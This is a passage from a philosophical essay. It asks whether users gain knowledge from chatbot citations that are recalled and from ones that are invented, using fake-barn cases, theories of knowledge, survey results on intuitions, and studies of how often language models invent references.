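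However, the user probably also believes the less specific claim that somebody has studied lighting on footbridges. If nobody had, the model would have invented a study, and the user would still have believed the claim. The test then implies that the user knows Hale studied the subject but doesn't know that anyone did, which is absurd. Saul Kripke raised the same difficulty for Nozick's sensitivity condition. He imagined a district with fake barns, where nobody can make a fake red one. Under Nozick's condition, someone looking at a real red barn there could know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

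The wider version of safety avoids this result because it also counts other beliefs that the user could easily have formed in the same way. If the user could easily have asked about handrails, the false belief they would have formed counts against both of their beliefs about lighting; otherwise, it counts against neither.

### Three verdicts on Henry

Philosophers who think that knowledge requires safety tend to deny that Henry knows, since he could easily have looked at a fake and been wrong. For the same reason, they would deny that the user knows about Hale's paper if the user could easily have asked about handrails.

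Sosa grants Henry a basic kind of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. Henry's eyes are working, the light is good, and he is right because of his ability to recognise barns, so his belief is apt. But Henry lacks reflective knowledge, which also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. He assumes he can tell a barn when he sees one, and he would have assumed the same in front of a fake. If a belief can owe its aptness partly to a source, as it seems to when a visitor asks for directions, the user has animal knowledge of Hale's paper. The user still lacks reflective knowledge, because they can't tell a recalled citation from an invented one.

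Explanationists ask whether the fact still explains the belief. Henry's case can be argued either way. The building has a barn's front because it is a barn, which suggests that this fact explains his belief. But the front alone would have convinced him, and most such fronts in this district have nothing behind them. An explanationist might therefore say that the rest of the barn makes no difference.

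The citation is a clearer case. The words "Hale (1987)" are on the screen because Hale published the paper, and a full explanation has to mention this. It doesn't have to mention what the model would have said about handrails. An explanationist can therefore say that the user knows about Hale's paper, whatever the verdict on Henry, and that the user who read "Marsh (1998)" doesn't know about Marsh's paper.

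### What people say about fake barns

Goldman's prediction about what people would say was only partly right. *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. The survey used a story with houses instead of barns. A tornado has destroyed most of the buildings in an area, and the locals have put up false fronts to keep the tourists coming. A driver called Gerald points out a cow and then one of the few real houses. Some respondents rated whether Gerald knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, on a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows").

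When Gerald had not yet passed any false fronts, the average rating was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house. People were less sure about the house, but still leaned towards saying he knew. When he had passed many, the house scored 4.51, but the difference from 4.11 could easily be due to chance. Age mattered more. People aged 30 or under gave the house 4.89 on average, while older people gave it 3.64.

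Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this story and two similar ones on 4,826 people in 19 countries and regions. They compared each story with a version that had no fakes and one in which the person mistook a fake for the real thing. The table shows the share who said the person knew.

| Story | True belief, no fakes | True belief among fakes | False belief |
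|---|---|---|---|
| A house among false fronts | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| An animal among lookalikes | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| A diamond among imitations | 35% | 18% | 10% |

The fakes lowered the share of people who said the person knew in every story, so Goldman was right that they matter to people. But in the story about houses they lowered it by only 13 percentage points, whereas making the belief false lowered it by 43. The choice of story also made a large difference. Only 35% thought that the person with the diamond knew what it was even when there were no imitations, so the 50% for the house does not show that people are evenly split on fake barns. The researchers also had to exclude nearly half of those who completed the survey, mostly because they got questions about the stories wrong.

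Other wording produces much higher figures. Turri's *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases* describes an experiment in which a boy points at a building and asks his mother if it is a barn. When it was the only real barn among fakes, 83% of people chose the answer that she knows it's a barn and should tell him so, compared with 94% when it was the only expensive barn among cheap ones. Turri concludes that philosophers have learned to deny something that nearly everyone, including themselves, would otherwise accept. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because each answer combined a judgment about what she knows with one about what she should say, and some people may have chosen mainly based on the second.

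An experiment that Turri and colleagues used to distinguish kinds of luck separates Hale's paper from Marsh's quite well. Emma buys a stone in a jeweller's and puts it in her pocket, believing she now has a diamond there. In the first version, the stone is a diamond, and a thief tries to steal it but fails. More than 80% of people said Emma knew she had a diamond in her pocket. In the second, the stone is a fake and the thief takes it, but Emma's grandmother had long ago sewn a real diamond into the same pocket. Fewer than 20% said she knew. A recalled citation among inventions resembles the first version, and an invented citation that matches a real paper resembles the second.

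None of these people were judging a chatbot. Gerald's eyes work properly and somebody else puts up the false fronts that might fool him, whereas a chatbot produces its own fakes. People who disregard a few false fronts might be less forgiving of an informant who makes things up.

### "One big Gettier case"

Some writers think all of a chatbot's true answers are spoiled, including the recalled ones. In their essay for VentureBeat, Kallay and Gehrman call true AI content "one big Gettier case". They draw on *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, which uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for its truth. According to Kallay and Gehrman, a model only predicts how a pattern of text is likely to continue, so any evidence for its claims in the training text plays no role in the output.

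That last step is true of the invented "Marsh (1998)" but false of "Hale (1987)". The model outputs "Hale (1987)" because references to Hale's paper changed its parameters during training. This doesn't require the model to care about truth, just as a passenger can learn train times from a photocopied timetable though the photocopier has no concern for them.

A defender of the general claim cannot show that both answers are lucky just by arguing that the model calculates which word is likely to come next each time, and that people attach the labels "recalled" and "invented" afterwards. That description is too coarse, because a similar one fits a student who writes down whatever comes to mind for two exam questions, having learned one answer and made up the other.

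The work of Saynova and colleagues suggests that recall and guesswork also differ inside at least some very old models. If current models likewise use different internal processes to recall some answers and invent others, it is harder still to treat all of their true outputs as one kind of accident. The recalled answers would come from a process that depends on records of the facts. Explanationists and defenders of aptness could then count those answers as well founded and call only the true inventions lucky.

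This reply depends mainly on the answers having different causes, and it doesn't require finding two separate processes. If the developers had removed every reference to Hale's paper from the training text, the model would not have named it, but the removal would not have turned an invented citation about handrails into a recalled one.

Partly remembered citations are neither wholly invented nor wholly well-founded. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, when GPT-4.1 got a reference partly wrong, it tended to reproduce the first author, year and title exactly and fill in the rest with plausible details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a printed reference with a real title and the correct venue but authors who had nothing to do with the paper.

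A weaker version of Kallay and Gehrman's claim can still be defended, in which every true answer is at best like a real barn in a district full of fakes. Pritchard's argument that chatbots are generally right but could easily be wrong leads to much the same view. Whether this view is correct depends on how often chatbots invent answers and on which questions they do so.

### How common the inventions are

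Inventions are common when models cite from memory. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and searched three databases for them. The share with no good match ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are somewhat too high, because a web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real. Several of the models were also small and cheap. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a wider range, from 14% to 95%, across 13 models.

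Many chatbots can now search the web, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses neither worked nor appeared in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those pages had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real. The highest rate came from a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that writes long research reports. Newer models have replaced all of these systems and may well have lower rates.

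Inventions are more common on some subjects than others. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. *GhostCite* found that well-known titles recurred from one run to the next, while models more often invented the less prominent ones. It also found that the rate of invention rose with the supposed publication date, from about 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Similarly, GPT-4.1 recalled much-cited papers more accurately than others.

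Models that can search are also more dependable on some things than others. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones, and 65.0% for very recent ones. Since the request named the paper, the study measures errors in the details rather than invented works. Most of the errors were omissions, and the models made up only 1.8% of the details.

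Even on a familiar subject, a real reference may be listed alongside an invented one. Suppose a user asks for ten references on depression and each has an independent 6% chance of being invented. The chance that the list contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. If each has a 28% chance, it is about 96%. A user who believes a list containing an invention has accepted a fake, rather than merely come near one, like a driver who has already taken several false fronts for real houses. In Colaço and colleagues' survey, having already accepted fakes made no clear difference to whether people thought Gerald knew about the real house.

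Printed bibliographies contain some fakes too. *GhostCite* examined about 2.2 million citations in computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 and flagged 2,530 as possibly invalid, or roughly one in 870. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 invented references in papers on computing education, and the number at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Few people would say that these stop readers from learning about real papers from the other references. So a few fakes somewhere in the literature don't spoil the rest, and anyone who thinks a chatbot's fakes spoil its well-founded answers has to say how many fakes it takes, or how close they must be to those answers.

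### The same error rate, spread out or concentrated

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 requests for a citation, 800 on well-known topics such as depression and 200 on obscure ones such as footbridge lighting. Each invents 100 citations and recalls the other 900 correctly.

| Chatbot | Inventions on well-known topics | Inventions on obscure topics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10% |
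| Concentrated | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 96 of 200 (48%) | 10% |

A user asks each chatbot for a paper on depression, and each correctly recalls a famous one. Explanationists would say that in both cases the user knows the paper exists, because its existence explains the answer. Sosa could also grant the user animal knowledge in both cases.

For a defender of safety, the verdict depends on which questions count as close. If every request for a citation counts as close, the two chatbots are equally risky, and the user knows in both cases or in neither. If only requests about well-known topics count, the risk is 10% with the first chatbot and 0.5% with the second. The user may then know about the paper from the second chatbot but not from the first. Someone who allows no false beliefs in close worlds must still ask whether any of the four remaining inventions was close.

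Counting only similar topics seems more sensible. What a chatbot would have said about footbridges doesn't threaten the knowledge of someone asking about depression, just as a fake barn in Sweden doesn't threaten Henry's. Real models seem more like the chatbot whose inventions are concentrated than the one whose inventions are evenly spread. So even if knowledge requires safety, it doesn't follow that inventions on obscure topics prevent users from learning about famous papers. If inventions on famous topics are rare enough, the claim that every true output is a Gettier case fails on all three accounts for true answers about famous papers.

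The case of Hale's paper is harder, because the concentrated chatbot invents 48% of its citations on obscure topics. Defenders of safety would say that the user doesn't know the paper exists, while explanationists would say that the user does. People may be reluctant to call this knowledge partly because they doubt that the user's belief is justified. A user who knew how often the chatbot invents citations on obscure topics would have little reason to believe any of them.

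Developers can also remove inventions before a user sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a similar tool looked up every citation in a complete database and deleted those without a match. The model would recall Hale's paper as before, but a user could no longer easily come to believe in a nonexistent paper. On the safety view, the tool could therefore turn the user's true belief into knowledge, whereas on the explanationist view the user already had knowledge without the tool.

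The tool would make more of a difference to "Marsh (1998)". The model would still have invented the citation, but the user would now see it only because the database lists Marsh's paper. The paper's existence would then help to explain why the user believes in it, so both views could count the belief as knowledge, even though the model had only guessed.
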